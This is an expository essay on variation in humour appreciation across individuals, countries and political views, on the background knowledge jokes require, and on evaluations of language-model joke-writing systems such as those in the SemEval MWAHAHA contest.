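People agree much more about whether something is a joke than about how funny it is. In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2018) collected about 27,000 Spanish tweets, many from humorous accounts, and asked visitors to a public website whether each tweet was intended to be humorous. Those who said yes rated it from one ("not funny") to five ("excellent") by choosing an emoji. The final corpus has 107,634 judgements, about four per tweet.

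Castro and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how much people disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ratings of funniness, the version they used also counts "not funny" against "excellent" as a larger disagreement than two neighbouring ratings. Alpha was 0.57 for whether a tweet was humorous and 0.16 for how funny it was. They concluded that a machine could not assign a single funniness score to a tweet.

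The two figures partly reflect different questions. *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, a review of experiments, describes a distinction between joke competence, the ability of people who share a culture to recognise a joke, and humour competence, the judgement of whether it is funny. Someone can recognise a bad pun as an attempt at humour without being amused. Castro and colleagues deliberately asked whether a tweet was intended to be humorous. An earlier version of their website left it less clear whether "not humorous" meant that a tweet wasn't a joke or was a bad one, and agreement on that version was only 0.37.

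The low alpha for funniness reflects more than differences in taste. Alpha also falls if two people rank the tweets identically but one of them uses lower numbers, or if people click carelessly. When ratings are treated as ordinary numbers, alpha is roughly the joke's share of the variance, so the 0.16 for these tweets is comparable to the 8% for jokes on Jester. It doesn't show how the rest of the variance divides between generosity, interaction and noise. The choice of tweets may also have lowered alpha, because those that the majority called humorous averaged only 1.35 out of 5, and it is hard for people to agree on a ranking when almost everything is near the bottom.

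Some of the disagreement seems to come from a lack of practice or care. Among the eleven people who had each judged more than a thousand tweets, alpha was 0.63 for humorous intent but still only 0.26 for funniness. These volunteers were unusually devoted to rating tweets, though, so they may have had more in common with each other than the other visitors did.

### Countries and the people in them

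A difference between two countries can be real and still explain little of the disagreement among their people. Suppose two countries have 100 people each. In the first, 60 people rate joke A 8 and joke B 2, and the other 40 do the reverse. In the second, the numbers are swapped. If everyone hears the same joke, the average rating is 5. If each country hears the joke most of its people prefer, the average rises to 5.6, because 60% of people rate their joke 8 and 40% rate it 2. If each person hears their own favourite, the average is 8. The difference between the countries accounts for only 4% of the variance in the ratings, and the other 96% comes from differences between people in the same country.

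To tell whether differences between countries matter more than differences within them, researchers would need many people in each country to rate the same jokes, preferably twice. They would then have to split the variation in which jokes people prefer into a part shared by people in the same country and a part particular to each person.

LaughLab was probably the largest attempt to compare humour across countries. According to Mayer's *Different jokes, different folks*, the psychologist Richard Wiseman and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire invited people to submit their favourite jokes to a website and rate other people's. They received more than 40,000 jokes from 70 countries, and close to 2 million people rated them. Germans gave the highest ratings, and Belgians liked surreal jokes, such as one about why ducks have webbed feet. Wiseman attributed the differences largely to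 upbringing.

Only the result for Belgians concerns taste in jokes. High ratings from Germans could mean that Germans rate every joke more generously without preferring different ones. We also do not know how closely the visitors resembled their compatriots, because nobody drew a sample from any country's population. The German ratings came from Germans who heard about a British joke website and decided to use it. Two million visitors can give a very precise average for users of the site, but a large sample does not correct for who chose to visit.

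*Humor styles across 28 countries* (Schermer, Rogoza and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study with a standard questionnaire, covering 8,361 people and 21 languages. It used the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which asks how people use humour and scores them on four styles: affiliative (joking to bring people together), self-enhancing (keeping one's spirits up), aggressive (at others' expense) and self-defeating (at one's own). Affiliative humour typically scored highest. The samples from Hungary, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia had high scores for self-enhancing humour, and Japan's had the lowest. But Schermer and colleagues saw more similarities than differences between countries. Men and women differed in similar ways in almost all of them, and the styles were related to age and to one another in similar ways too.

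They also warn that the questionnaire worked badly in some samples. Questions meant to measure the same style did not always get consistent answers, and the answers did not always group into the four styles. In those samples, a low average may reflect how a question was translated more than a nation's sense of humour. The study is also only indirectly about jokes, since a person who often teases their friends may not enjoy a joke that a machine writes about someone else.

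*Cultural tightness reduces a person's ability to be funny* (Dolan, 2026) describes six studies by Yi Cao, Yubo Hou, Yijiang Wang and Li-Jun Ji, published in *American Psychologist*, that distinguish making humour from enjoying it. "Tight" cultures enforce their norms strictly and punish people who break them, while "loose" ones are more permissive. In the study that compared the most countries, 441 people from China, India and Norway (tight) and from the United States and Australia (loose) wrote captions for photographs and rated eight jokes. People from the tight cultures wrote less funny captions. They also enjoyed the jokes less, but this difference was very weak in comparison.

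The result for captions has a possible weakness, because in that earlier study of Chinese and American students, native speakers from each country rated their own country's captions. If Chinese judges mark more harshly than American judges, Chinese captions will score lower even when they are equally funny. The last two studies avoid this problem by comparing people within each country. Chinese and American students read about a fictional society with either strict or relaxed rules, and in both countries those who read about the strict one then wrote less funny endings to jokes. Reading about a society is a much weaker influence than growing up in one, but the result makes it more plausible that strict norms hold back people's joking.

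The finding about enjoyment matters most for a language model, because the model writes the jokes itself. People in five countries enjoyed the same eight jokes about equally on average, which seems encouraging, but an average can hide disagreement over individual jokes. Ann and Ben also enjoy their two jokes equally on average, although neither likes the other's favourite. Two countries could likewise give eight jokes the same average rating and disagree about every one of them.

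Two comparisons of China and the United States do find differences of this kind. *Beyond Laughter* (2026) reports from five studies that Chinese people were more likely than Americans to produce and appreciate humour with a deeper meaning. Cao and Ji told Dolan that Chinese humour is often "seriocomic", mixing the humorous with the serious, and that this may be why Western audiences sometimes find it less funny. *The Impact of Culture and Social Distance on Humor Appreciation* reports that Chinese participants enjoyed jokes about distant people more than jokes about people close to them, and were more willing to share them. Among Americans, social distance made little difference. Benign violation theory offers an explanation. A violation can seem harmless because it is remote, and people may vary in how remote they need it to be.

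A prompt-writer could use such findings, for example by asking for jokes about strangers when the audience is Chinese. The benefit would depend on how many people in each country share the preference. If the split is like the 60 to 40 in the imaginary example, an instruction based on country would please a few more people but still fail with many.

Humour ratings also differ by age and sex. *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) analysed more than 120,000 ratings of humour and offence. Women tended to rate humour lower and offence higher than men, and more often said they didn't get a joke. The oldest group also said this more often, while people aged 26 to 40 said it least often and gave the highest humour ratings. Offence was weakly associated with lower humour ratings overall, and the association grew stronger with age. This result is the most useful for choosing a joke, because it implies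 that an edgy joke loses more of its humour with older listeners. With so many ratings, though, even a tiny difference can be statistically reliable, and Rosenbusch and Visser found that age and gender hardly improved their predictions.

Even when two groups of people judge the same things, it is hard to tell what causes a difference between the groups. Higashi had ratings of the same artworks from a large general sample and from 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China. Individual tastes were much more alike in the smaller sample. Culture might explain this, but the samples also differed in age, recruitment method and rating scale, and Higashi says that two samples cannot show which of these differences was responsible. Studies of humour face the same problem whenever they compare, say, Chinese students with American ones.

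Language also makes it hard to compare how people in different countries rate jokes. Researchers can translate the jokes, but then a low rating in one country may only mean that a pun didn't work in translation. Or they can use one language everywhere, as Rosenbusch and Visser did when they gave English jokes to a mostly German sample. But participants who understand English well may also have picked up some English humour.

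None of this research separates the part of the interaction due to country from the part due to individuals, so we can't say for certain which matters more. For short jokes on familiar subjects, differences within a country are probably larger than differences between countries. Enjoyment of the same jokes varied little from country to country, and humour styles were broadly alike, but individuals in the rating studies disagreed a great deal. However, a researcher choosing jokes to show in five countries has good reason to leave out any that people in only one of them would understand, and this removes many of the cases in which country matters most. For example, Ritchie's line about George Best's drinks would surely get very different ratings in Manchester and São Paulo.

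## Finding what a joke requires its audience to know and believe

If the joke about George Best's drinks got low ratings in São Paulo, the ratings wouldn't show why. People there may never have heard of Best's drinking, or may know about it and find it too sad to laugh at. A sentence of background would help people who hadn't heard of it, but not people who found it sad. To tell these cases apart, we need to work out what the joke requires of its audience.

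### Conditional jokes

Ted Cohen initially divided jokes into conditional ones, which work only if the audience supplies something, and pure ones, which would presuppose nothing and so reach everyone. First Things' *Pure Jokes* quotes his conclusion that pure jokes don't exist, because the audience must at least understand the language. He still thought it useful to ask how strongly conditional a joke is and what kind of condition it has.

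Cohen called a joke "hermetic" if it requires its audience to know or believe something, according to *Comedy is no laughing matter*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book. In one of his weakly hermetic jokes, a college president wants a first-rate department on a small budget. An adviser says mathematicians would be cheap because they need only pencils, paper and wastebaskets. Philosophers would be cheaper still because they don't need the wastebaskets. A listener needs only a vague idea of what philosophers do. In a strongly hermetic joke, a man outside a theatre refuses a beggar by quoting "Neither a borrower nor a lender be" and credits Shakespeare. The beggar swears at him and credits David Mamet. The joke works only for people who know that Mamet is a playwright whose characters swear a great deal.

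Cohen gives a reason not to make every joke as weakly conditional as possible. People who meet a joke's condition often enjoy knowing that they do, and sharing the background with the teller creates a kind of intimacy. If he is right, a joke that requires almost nothing of its audience reaches more people but loses some of what makes a joke enjoyable. He argued this from examples and didn't measure it.

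### A check for any joke

Cohen said that the audience may have to supply something to get a joke or to be amused by it. A writer can turn this idea into five questions about a joke. Which language must the listener understand? Which specialist terms must they know? Which people and events must they know about? What attitude must they have towards the joke's subject or target? What must they accept as a fit subject for joking?

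Each answer can be classified by imagining a listener who lacks only that one thing. The joke requires knowledge if this listener would be puzzled, and an attitude or a tolerance if they would fully understand it but not laugh.

Programmers joke that there are 10 kinds of people, those who understand binary and those who don't. In binary, the number system computers use, the digits count ones, twos, fours and so on, so "10" means two. A reader who doesn't know this expects ten kinds of people but finds only two listed.

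The political example comes from Stephen Colbert, an American comedian who for years played a conservative television pundit and rarely broke character. In 2007 he asked the news anchor Anderson Cooper what was wrong with the ice melting, since "maybe now Greenland will actually turn green".

The local example is a Bengali meme showing the sorrow of cows that return unsold from the Qurbani market. Qurbani is the sacrifice of livestock at the Muslim festival of Eid al-Adha, so the cows are sad that they were not bought for slaughter.

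| What the joke requires | 10 kinds of people | Greenland | Unsold cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Any that writes numbers with these digits, but only in writing | One in which "Greenland" sounds like "green" | Bengali, for the caption |
| Specialist terms | Binary | None | None |
| People and events | None | Global warming and, ideally, Colbert's character | The festival, and what happens to the cows that people buy |
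| Attitude | Some liking for clever in-jokes | Readiness to laugh at one side of the climate debate | Readiness to imagine a cow's feelings for fun |
| Limits of taste | Almost none | Climate change can be funny | Slaughter and a religious festival can be funny |

The check reveals some requirements that are easy to miss. The binary joke fails when told aloud, because saying "ten" hides the second meaning and saying "two" gives it away. The Greenland joke works in German, where the island is *Grönland* and green is *grün*, but not in French, where the words are *Groenland* and *vert*.

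A listener can know a stereotype without believing it, and so can follow a joke about stingy Scots without thinking that Scots are stingy. When a joke uses a stereotype, the check should list the stereotype as knowledge, and separately record whether the listener has to believe it, or merely not mind it, to laugh.

The main weakness of the check is that people overlook the knowledge and beliefs they share with everyone around them. A joke-writer in Manchester may not notice that a joke depends on knowing who George Best was. It therefore helps to have an outsider do the check, or a language model, if it is good enough at spotting such assumptions.

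### Understanding a joke without enjoying it

Someone who doesn't laugh at the binary joke may not know binary, or may be a programmer who has heard it many times. Both might give it the same low rating, but an explanation could help only the first.

In *Humor comprehension and appreciation*, Heintz, Forabosco and colleagues (2023) studied how understanding a joke relates to being amused by it. They gave 238 Italian adults 20 jokes. In one, a bartender asks Descartes whether he would like another drink, Descartes replies "I don't think…", and he disappears. A reader who doesn't know "I think, therefore I am" won't understand the joke. Another joke makes fun of a Chinese accent, and a reader is more likely to object to it than to be confused by it.

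Heintz and colleagues found that people who understood a particular joke better tended to find it funnier. The relationship was weaker when they analysed the jokes together. So amusement seems to depend more on understanding the particular joke than on being good at understanding jokes in general.

Participants who did a comprehension task before rating the jokes gave lower funniness ratings than those who only rated them. The task may have spoiled the jokes by making people analyse them, made the jokes stale by the time people rated them, or shown people that they hadn't understood a joke they would otherwise have called funny. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right, but researchers who want to measure both comprehension and enjoyment should ask about enjoyment first, or put the two questions to different people.

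There is also evidence that effort itself reduces amusement. PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* reports four experiments with 999 people from an American university. In one, participants saw eight memes, four of which the researchers had made harder to see by reducing their exposure and colour. Faded colours are very different from missing knowledge, but if the headline's conclusion applies to both, a listener who has to stop and remember who David Mamet is will laugh less than one who knows at once, even though both get the joke.

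So a system probably can't save a joke by explaining it. An explanation can help a puzzled listener understand the joke, but by then the surprise is lost, and the listener has more to think through. Background probably helps more before the punch line, when a comedian can work it into the set-up.

### Puns in another language

A listener who doesn't speak the language of a joke can't get it. Translation solves this for jokes that depend only on a situation, but puns are harder to translate, and recent contests show that the difficulty varies a lot from pun to pun.

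*Overview of the CLEF 2025 JOKER Task 2* (Ermakova, Bosser and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which nine teams built systems to translate English puns into French. A native French speaker training as a translator judged 1,297 translations of 50 puns, and 37.5% of the translations contained wordplay and kept at least part of the meaning. "I used to be a banker but I lost interest" was easy to translate because the French *intérêt* has the same two meanings. No system could translate a pun on "adze", an axe-like tool whose name sounds like "adds". For a quarter of the puns, the judge accepted three translations or fewer.

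Another 80 of the translations contained wordplay but lost the original meaning, so the contest counted them as failures. One turned a joke about chip vendors and "dough" into a joke about farmers and *blé*, which means wheat and is also slang for money. But a system that only has to amuse French people needn't keep the original meaning. Counting these 80 as successes raises the rate from 37.5% to about 44%, though some may still be poor jokes.

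In *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions*, Taylor, Brikman and Awate (2026) searched systematically for new French wordplay. Their program identifies the two subjects that an English pun connects and lists French words for each. It then adds related words and phrases to both lists and looks for pairs that sound alike. Language models write candidate jokes, using any pairs found as suggestions, and some of the same models then choose among the jokes.

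The search found at least one pair for 50.8% of 4,061 puns, up from 14% for the team's previous system. But the winning joke used one of the suggested pairs for only 141 puns, or 3.5% of the total. In nearly every case, the models choosing the winner picked a joke built some other way. This suggests that failed searches aren't the central bottleneck, although Taylor and colleagues say they are. A search that finds no pair therefore doesn't show that no French pun is possible.

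The quality of those winning jokes is hard to judge because language models identify wordplay more readily than people do. In one set of French translations, Ermakova and colleagues found that people identified wordplay in 44%, while four language models identified it in 64% to 94%. One possible reason is that the models had access to the English pun and counted it as preserved in the translation.

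For a system that writes new jokes, language is probably still the easiest requirement to meet, because the system can write a different joke about carpentry, or about something else, instead of preserving the one about the adze.

### Jargon, news and local knowledge

A language model is trained on far more text than any comedian has read, so it should handle specialist terms and references well. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, tested this by asking eight models to explain 600 jokes. A quarter were puns on a word with two meanings, a quarter were puns on words that sound alike, and the rest were popular jokes from Reddit. Half of the Reddit jokes required only common sense, and the other half required knowledge of particular people or events. One joke in the second half says that new Teslas come with an Elon Musk instead of a new-car smell.

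One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted it as good if it got at least 4 on both. Puns on a word with two meanings were the easiest to explain, and topical jokes were the hardest. Based on the coefficients that Loakman and colleagues report, the odds of a good explanation were about three times as high for these puns as for topical jokes, but only about 6% lower for topical jokes than for the other Reddit jokes. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from something that popular Reddit jokes share, such as irony or an unstated premise, and little of it from topical references.

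Knowledge did matter in some cases. One joke suggests that the makers of Tide, a laundry detergent, could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of their new market in teenage snacks. It refers to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat detergent pods. In a comparison of six models, only the three largest mentioned the craze. One of the smaller models explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters.

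These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The jokes were also at least four years older than the models' training data. A joke about last week's news is a different problem, because a model has to look up an event that happened after its training.

*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a little cultural background helps models explain memes. The dataset has 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English, including the one about the cows. For each meme, annotators wrote a short note on its cultural background and three explanations of the joke. Models that can read images then explained each meme in one sentence, with and without the note.

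A model judge (a language model used in place of human raters) scored nine of the models from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.57 without the note and 3.43 with it. Three human raters who scored a smaller sample agreed closely, and their averages work out to 2.75 and 3.54. The note raised scores more for models with less knowledge. On the Bengali memes, GPT-5 Nano, a small model, went from 1.98 to 3.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 3.84 to 4.31.

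Some of this gain comes from notes that nearly explain the joke. For a meme about two Bangladeshi cricketers, the note says that they make similar mistakes, and the annotators' explanations say much the same. A model could score well on this meme by rewording the note.

Dipto and colleagues also classified the mistakes of two models and found that the notes corrected at most a third of those due to missing cultural knowledge, for either model in any of the languages. The notes often corrected an even smaller share of mistakes about wordplay, dialect and mixed languages. For Gemma 12B, the weaker model, they corrected between 5% and 15% of these. Each category contained few errors, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a sentence or two of background clearly isn't enough for a model to understand jokes as an insider would.

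Only 34% of the memes required cultural knowledge, and 17% required the reader to recognise a particular person or thing. Most were about familiar situations, such as children who cheer when their mother comes home from the market but pretend to study when their father comes home. Nearly half of the memes referred to things known internationally, and only about 1% to things known in a single region. People who post memes on public pages presumably want a wide audience, so jokes between friends or neighbours are likely to be much more local. Still, an outsider who could read the captions would understand much of what looks like foreign humour.

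### Political attitudes

Dipto and colleagues excluded political memes, which removed many of the jokes that people understand but still dislike. The Greenland joke illustrates the difference, because it could be mocking either people who shrug off global warming or the activists who worry about it. The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh had seriously argued that a green Greenland would be good.

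LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, studied how politics affects what people see in a joke. They showed 332 American students a three-minute clip of Colbert interviewing Amy Goodman, a left-wing broadcaster, and telling her that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. The more conservative the students were, the more they thought he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. More liberal students tended to think he was being satirical. But conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in how funny they found him.

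Some newspapers took the study to mean that conservatives didn't get the joke. In WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre called that a misreading. Conservatives knew that Colbert was playing a conservative, but they thought his real target was liberals. In effect, liberals and conservatives interpreted the same words as different jokes that suited their own views.

This case is weaker evidence than it looks that a single joke can please opposing audiences. Going by the reported coefficient, very conservative students found Colbert about 0.1 points funnier than very liberal ones on a five-point scale. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 points less funny to 0.6 points funnier, so there could be a real difference in either direction. About 95% of the students already watched the show at least sometimes, so people who couldn't stand Colbert were probably missing from the sample. The effect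 is also hard to repeat. LaMarre said that it depends on a performer who stays ambiguous on and off camera, and that satire by well-known conservatives such as Glenn Beck doesn't work the same way because viewers already know their views.

Disagreement over a joke is easier to find when its target is obvious. *Where's your sense of humor?* (Buie, Ford and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 449 people on memes that disparage a group or institution. The experiments drew on moral foundations theory, which separates concerns about harm and fairness to individuals from concerns that bind a group together, such as loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals found memes that violated concerns about harm and fairness less funny and more offensive than conservatives did. On average, liberals give these concerns more weight and conservatives give the binding concerns more weight, so the same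 meme can be a harmless violation to one person and a serious one to another.

Audiences also infer something about a person from the jokes they make. *From humor to political dispositions* (2023) reports an experiment in which 202 people judged someone by the memes he posted. They thought him more conservative if he had posted a meme disparaging immigrants, and more liberal if he had posted one disparaging religion. That impression can affect how funny the joke seems. In *Why we laugh or lash out* (2025), a University of Colorado Boulder interview about political jokes, the researcher says that people may give their own side the benefit of the doubt and hear the same line from the other side as an attack. If people judge a chatbot as they judge a person, one political joke could change how they hear the next.

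Avoiding political subjects might not entirely avoid the problem, because liberals and conservatives may also differ over a joke's form. Young, a researcher at the University of Delaware, thinks satire tends to be liberal because of how irony works, not because of its targets. PsyPost's *Underlying psychological traits could explain why political satire tends to be liberal* describes a study in which Young had 305 people evaluate ironic and exaggerated versions of jokes about apolitical topics.

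### Which requirements more knowledge can meet

A model that knows more about the world can write in more languages, use specialist terms correctly and recognise more references. Training, a search engine or a short note can supply this knowledge. But the listener also needs to know what the joke refers to. A model that knows about the detergent craze can explain the Tide joke to someone who has never heard of the craze, but that person probably still won't laugh.

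When the listener lacks knowledge that a joke requires, the model can put the missing fact in the set-up or choose a joke that doesn't need it. Both are easier with some information about the listener. Without any, the model can rely on what nearly everyone knows, but the joke then loses the intimacy that Cohen valued. It can also guess what the listener knows, but it might guess wrong and bore programmers by explaining binary.

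A listener who knows everything relevant may still not find a joke funny because of their attitudes or limits of taste. More facts about immigration will not make a joke at immigrants' expense funny to someone who thinks it cruel. The model instead needs information about the listener so that it can choose another target or subject.

The two kinds of requirement can overlap, because knowing a fact can sometimes change how harmless a joke seems. One such fact is the teller's identity, as in Gaut's example of a joke about the Irish. A human comedian can often convey this just by appearing on stage. A language model has no nationality or childhood that could excuse a risky joke, so it has fewer ways to make one acceptable.

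A note about Qurbani would help a reader in Texas who had never heard of the festival understand the joke about the unsold cows. It wouldn't help a reader who objects to animal sacrifice, and it might make the joke worse for them by explaining that the cows that did sell were sacrificed.

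## Writing one prompt for everyone

A system that can't distinguish a reader in Texas from one in Dhaka has to treat them alike, so it can show the meme about the unsold cows to both or to neither. In the notation introduced earlier, its policy is π(*y* | *x*), because the probability of each joke *y* depends only on the request *x*. A system with information about its reader can instead use π(*y* | *x*, *a*), where *a* stands for the audience. The audience might be a country, an age group, or one person and everything they have laughed at.

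A fixed prompt produces the first kind of policy, however long or clever it is. Many joke-writing systems chain several prompts, so that one plans a joke, another writes it and a third picks the best draft. The chain still counts as a fixed prompt if nothing in it depends on who is listening.

### What it costs to treat everyone alike

Suppose 60% of a system's listeners belong to audience A and 40% to audience B, and the system has three jokes to choose from.

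| Joke | Amuses in A | Amuses in B | Amuses overall | Worst-served audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 58% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 44% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If everyone must hear the same joke, the best choice is joke 3, a mild one that is neither audience's favourite. Picking a joke at random wouldn't help, because the expected share of listeners amused would be some average of 58%, 44% and 60%. A system that can distinguish the audiences can tell joke 1 to A and joke 2 to B, which amuses 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86% of listeners.

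The same comparison works for any number of jokes and audiences. If P(*a*) is an audience's share of the listeners and *u*(*y*, *a*) is the chance that joke *y* amuses someone in it, then:

best fixed choice = the largest value, over all jokes *y*, of Σ P(*a*) *u*(*y*, *a*)

best matched choice = Σ P(*a*) × (the largest value, over all jokes *y*, of *u*(*y*, *a*))

The second figure can't be lower than the first, since a system with information about its audience can still tell everyone the same joke. The difference, 26 points here, is the most that this information can add.

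With these three jokes, a fixed prompt clearly amuses at least one audience much less than an informed model would. Joke 3 falls 30 points short of A's favourite and 20 short of B's. But the gap depends on which jokes are available. If a fourth joke amused 85% of each audience, the best fixed choice would reach 85% and matching jokes to audiences would reach only 88%. Higashi tentatively found that people who disagree about jokes mostly want the same qualities in different proportions, which gives some hope that such jokes exist, but a universal prompt also relies on the model finding them.

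The request also contains clues about the audience. For example, someone who asks for a cricket joke in Bengali is probably not in Texas. A fixed prompt can tell the model to guess the audience from such clues. Suppose the model guesses right with probability *q*, whichever audience it faces, and always tells the joke best suited to the audience it guessed. It then amuses 16% + 70% × *q* of its listeners, which beats joke 3 only if *q* is above about 63%. If it guessed right 55% of the time, it would amuse 54.5% of listeners, fewer than if it always told joke 3.

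A better strategy than always following the guess is to take account of the model's confidence in it. Joke 1 is the best choice when the probability that the listener belongs to A is above 62.5%, joke 2 is best when it is below about 33%, and joke 3 is best in between. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this strategy does at least as well on average as telling everyone joke 3. But a model may be overconfident, and a listener who gets a joke meant for somebody else may resent the stereotype behind the guess.

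The maximin rule chooses the policy whose worst-served audience does best, which protects audiences that a good average leaves out. In the table it picks joke 3, which also has the highest average, so following the rule doesn't reduce overall amusement. But if A grows to 65% of the listeners, joke 1 amuses 62% overall. A builder who cares only about the average will then switch to joke 1, gaining two points overall while the share of B amused falls from 60% to 10%. If A makes up 80% of the listeners, joke 1 amuses 74% overall, 14 points more than the maximin choice.

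The maximin rule can also let a tiny audience that rarely laughs determine the joke for everyone. For example, a third audience might make up 1% of listeners and laugh at joke 3 only 2% of the time and at jokes 1 and 2 never. A knock-knock joke might amuse 5% of this audience and 10% of everyone else. The rule would then choose the knock-knock joke over joke 3, raising the share who laugh by three points in the third audience but lowering it by 50 points among nearly everyone else. A builder can avoid this by measuring how far each joke falls short of each audience's favourite, and choosing the joke whose largest shortfall is smallest. This selects joke 3 again, because its largest shortfall is 30 points, against 80 for the knock-knock joke. This version also fits the original question better, because it measures how much each audience loses when the model doesn't know who is listening.

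### Instructions based on theories of humour

One way to look for jokes that work for everyone is to write a theory of humour into the prompt. *XplaiNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Bubus, Soyal and colleagues, 2026) describes BVAHAHA, a system that does this with benign violation theory. Its prompts take a news headline or two rare words and guide a model towards a violation that will seem harmless. Moderation steps called Gatekeepers then check the draft for hate speech and excessive emotional intensity, and send it back for revision if they find either. Finally, a model judge ranks the candidates from the points of view of several personas to approximate human preferences.

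According to the theory, a violation has to seem benign to the listener, but the Gatekeepers apply one standard of harm to everybody. They can catch a joke that almost anyone would find hateful. The story about the church that raffled off an SUV contains no hate speech and little emotion, so it would probably pass, although it amused fewer churchgoers than other people. A churchgoing persona might object to it at the ranking stage. The system would then have to weigh that objection against the other personas' amusement, as it would when choosing between joke 1 and joke 3.

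Plan2joke, described in *Aba_team at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Dikhtiar, Viter and colleagues, 2026), has separate instructions for puns, satire and irony. The paper calls these instructions a Humor Policy, where "policy" means written rules, not the probabilities π. A planner first produces a structured plan for the joke, and a second stage turns the plan into text. Separate instructions make sense because a pun needs a word with two readings, whereas satire needs a target. But although a rule for satire can require a target, it can't specify which one a particular listener would enjoy seeing mocked.

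Dikhtiar and colleagues also trained the model to follow the rules. They filtered large collections of jokes to reduce bias and the use of memorised templates, then trained small add-ons to the model on examples of inputs turned into plans and plans turned into jokes. Plan2joke therefore combines written rules with fine-tuning, so its performance can't be credited to the rules alone.

*HumorPlanSearch* (Dubey, 2025), the most ambitious of these systems, started with a generic template of eight reasoning steps about comic structure, timing and punch lines, meant to apply anywhere. In a preliminary study, 13 people aged 20 to 45 from mixed cultural backgrounds gave feedback, and Dubey concluded that the generic jokes could seem "dry". He then added one template for Indian humour and another for young Indians.

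For each topic, a model proposes 12 comic approaches and combines some of them. It also adapts approaches that scored well on earlier topics. A second model writes the jokes, and a filter drops any that are too similar to one already kept. A third model judges the rest and suggests how to improve the weaker approaches. Across nine topics, the full system scored 15.4% higher than a version that neither reused earlier approaches nor revised weak ones.

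That score combines a model judge's direct ratings, its ratings while playing an enthusiastic fan, a critic and an academic, its choices between pairs of jokes, and a measure of how closely the joke matches the topic. None of these measures how much anyone laughed. The same model judge also guided the revisions, so the full system had a chance to adapt to what that judge rates highly before the final scoring. Some of the 15.4% could be real improvement, but we can't tell how much from the figure.

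Sample jokes about start-up companies also suggest that a cultural template doesn't always produce cultural humour. The Indian template produced a remark that the rush for pizza in an office kitchen is "like a ninja battle, yaar". Without *yaar*, Hindi for "mate", the joke could be set in any office. By contrast, the joke for young Indians contains a pun on a Hindi word. A father advises his child to "be a unicorn, beta". A unicorn is a start-up worth over a billion dollars, and *beta* means "child" in Hindi and an unfinished version in the software industry. Only listeners who know both meanings of *beta* get the whole joke, though the pun may be accidental.

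### The MWAHAHA contest

SemEval, a long-running series of contests in language processing, ran the first open contest in general-purpose joke-writing by machine, with people rather than models as judges. The contest was called MWAHAHA, short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". To stop systems from reciting old jokes, the rules in SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) required each text joke to include two specified words that rarely occur together, or to relate to a given news headline. Teams could enter in English, Spanish or Chinese, and a separate English section was for captioning animated images in up to 20 words. The organisers supplied the inputs but no rated jokes to learn from.

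Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026) report in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 275 of the 300 final inputs in each language were headlines alone, 24 combined a headline with two words, and one had only the two words. So the contest's text section almost entirely tested jokes about the news.

Voters saw two jokes written for the same input and chose the funnier. Anyone on the internet could vote, except people who had helped submit a system, as Chiruzzo (2026) reminded entrants in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*. The organisers also paid people to vote through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, they used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a system with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of its comparisons.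 The organisers then recalculated the ratings on many random resamples of the votes to see how much they could vary by chance, and let systems share a rank when the votes didn't show a clear difference between them.

The contest attracted 37 teams, and the elaborate systems hardly beat a simple one. The organisers entered a baseline, a basic system for comparison, which gave simple prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that it tied for first place in every section. In English, nine systems shared first place, and the baseline had the highest rating at 1081, followed by BVAHAHA at 1079. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system, which came first in English and Chinese, tied with the baseline in both languages and had a lower rating than the baseline in English.

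The voting could detect a large difference. *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (semeval-2026-task-1-humor-gen, 2025) lists ratings from a trial round in which one English entry scored 1282 and the baseline 1096, and their margins of error did not overlap. No English entry stood out like that in the final.

A team's own tests can be misleading. *L52+-IIMAS-UNAM at SemEval-2026 Task 1 (MWAHAHA)* (Camacho Gonzalez, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a purely prompt-based system that generated several candidate jokes, refined and rewrote them, and guided the Spanish ones with stylistic patterns from a collection of Spanish humour. Team members who judged 180 outputs found these jokes much funnier than ones written in a single pass, but the contest's voters placed the system 24th of 31 in English and 12th of 16 in Spanish. The team attributed the low rankings to limited originality.

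These results favour a short universal prompt over a long one. A few simple instructions to a strong model did as well as anything in the contest, so pages of comic theory may have added little to what the model had already learned. But the teams used different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the prompt. Šuppa and colleagues, for instance, submitted jokes by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their entry differed from the baseline in its model as well as in its more complicated prompt.

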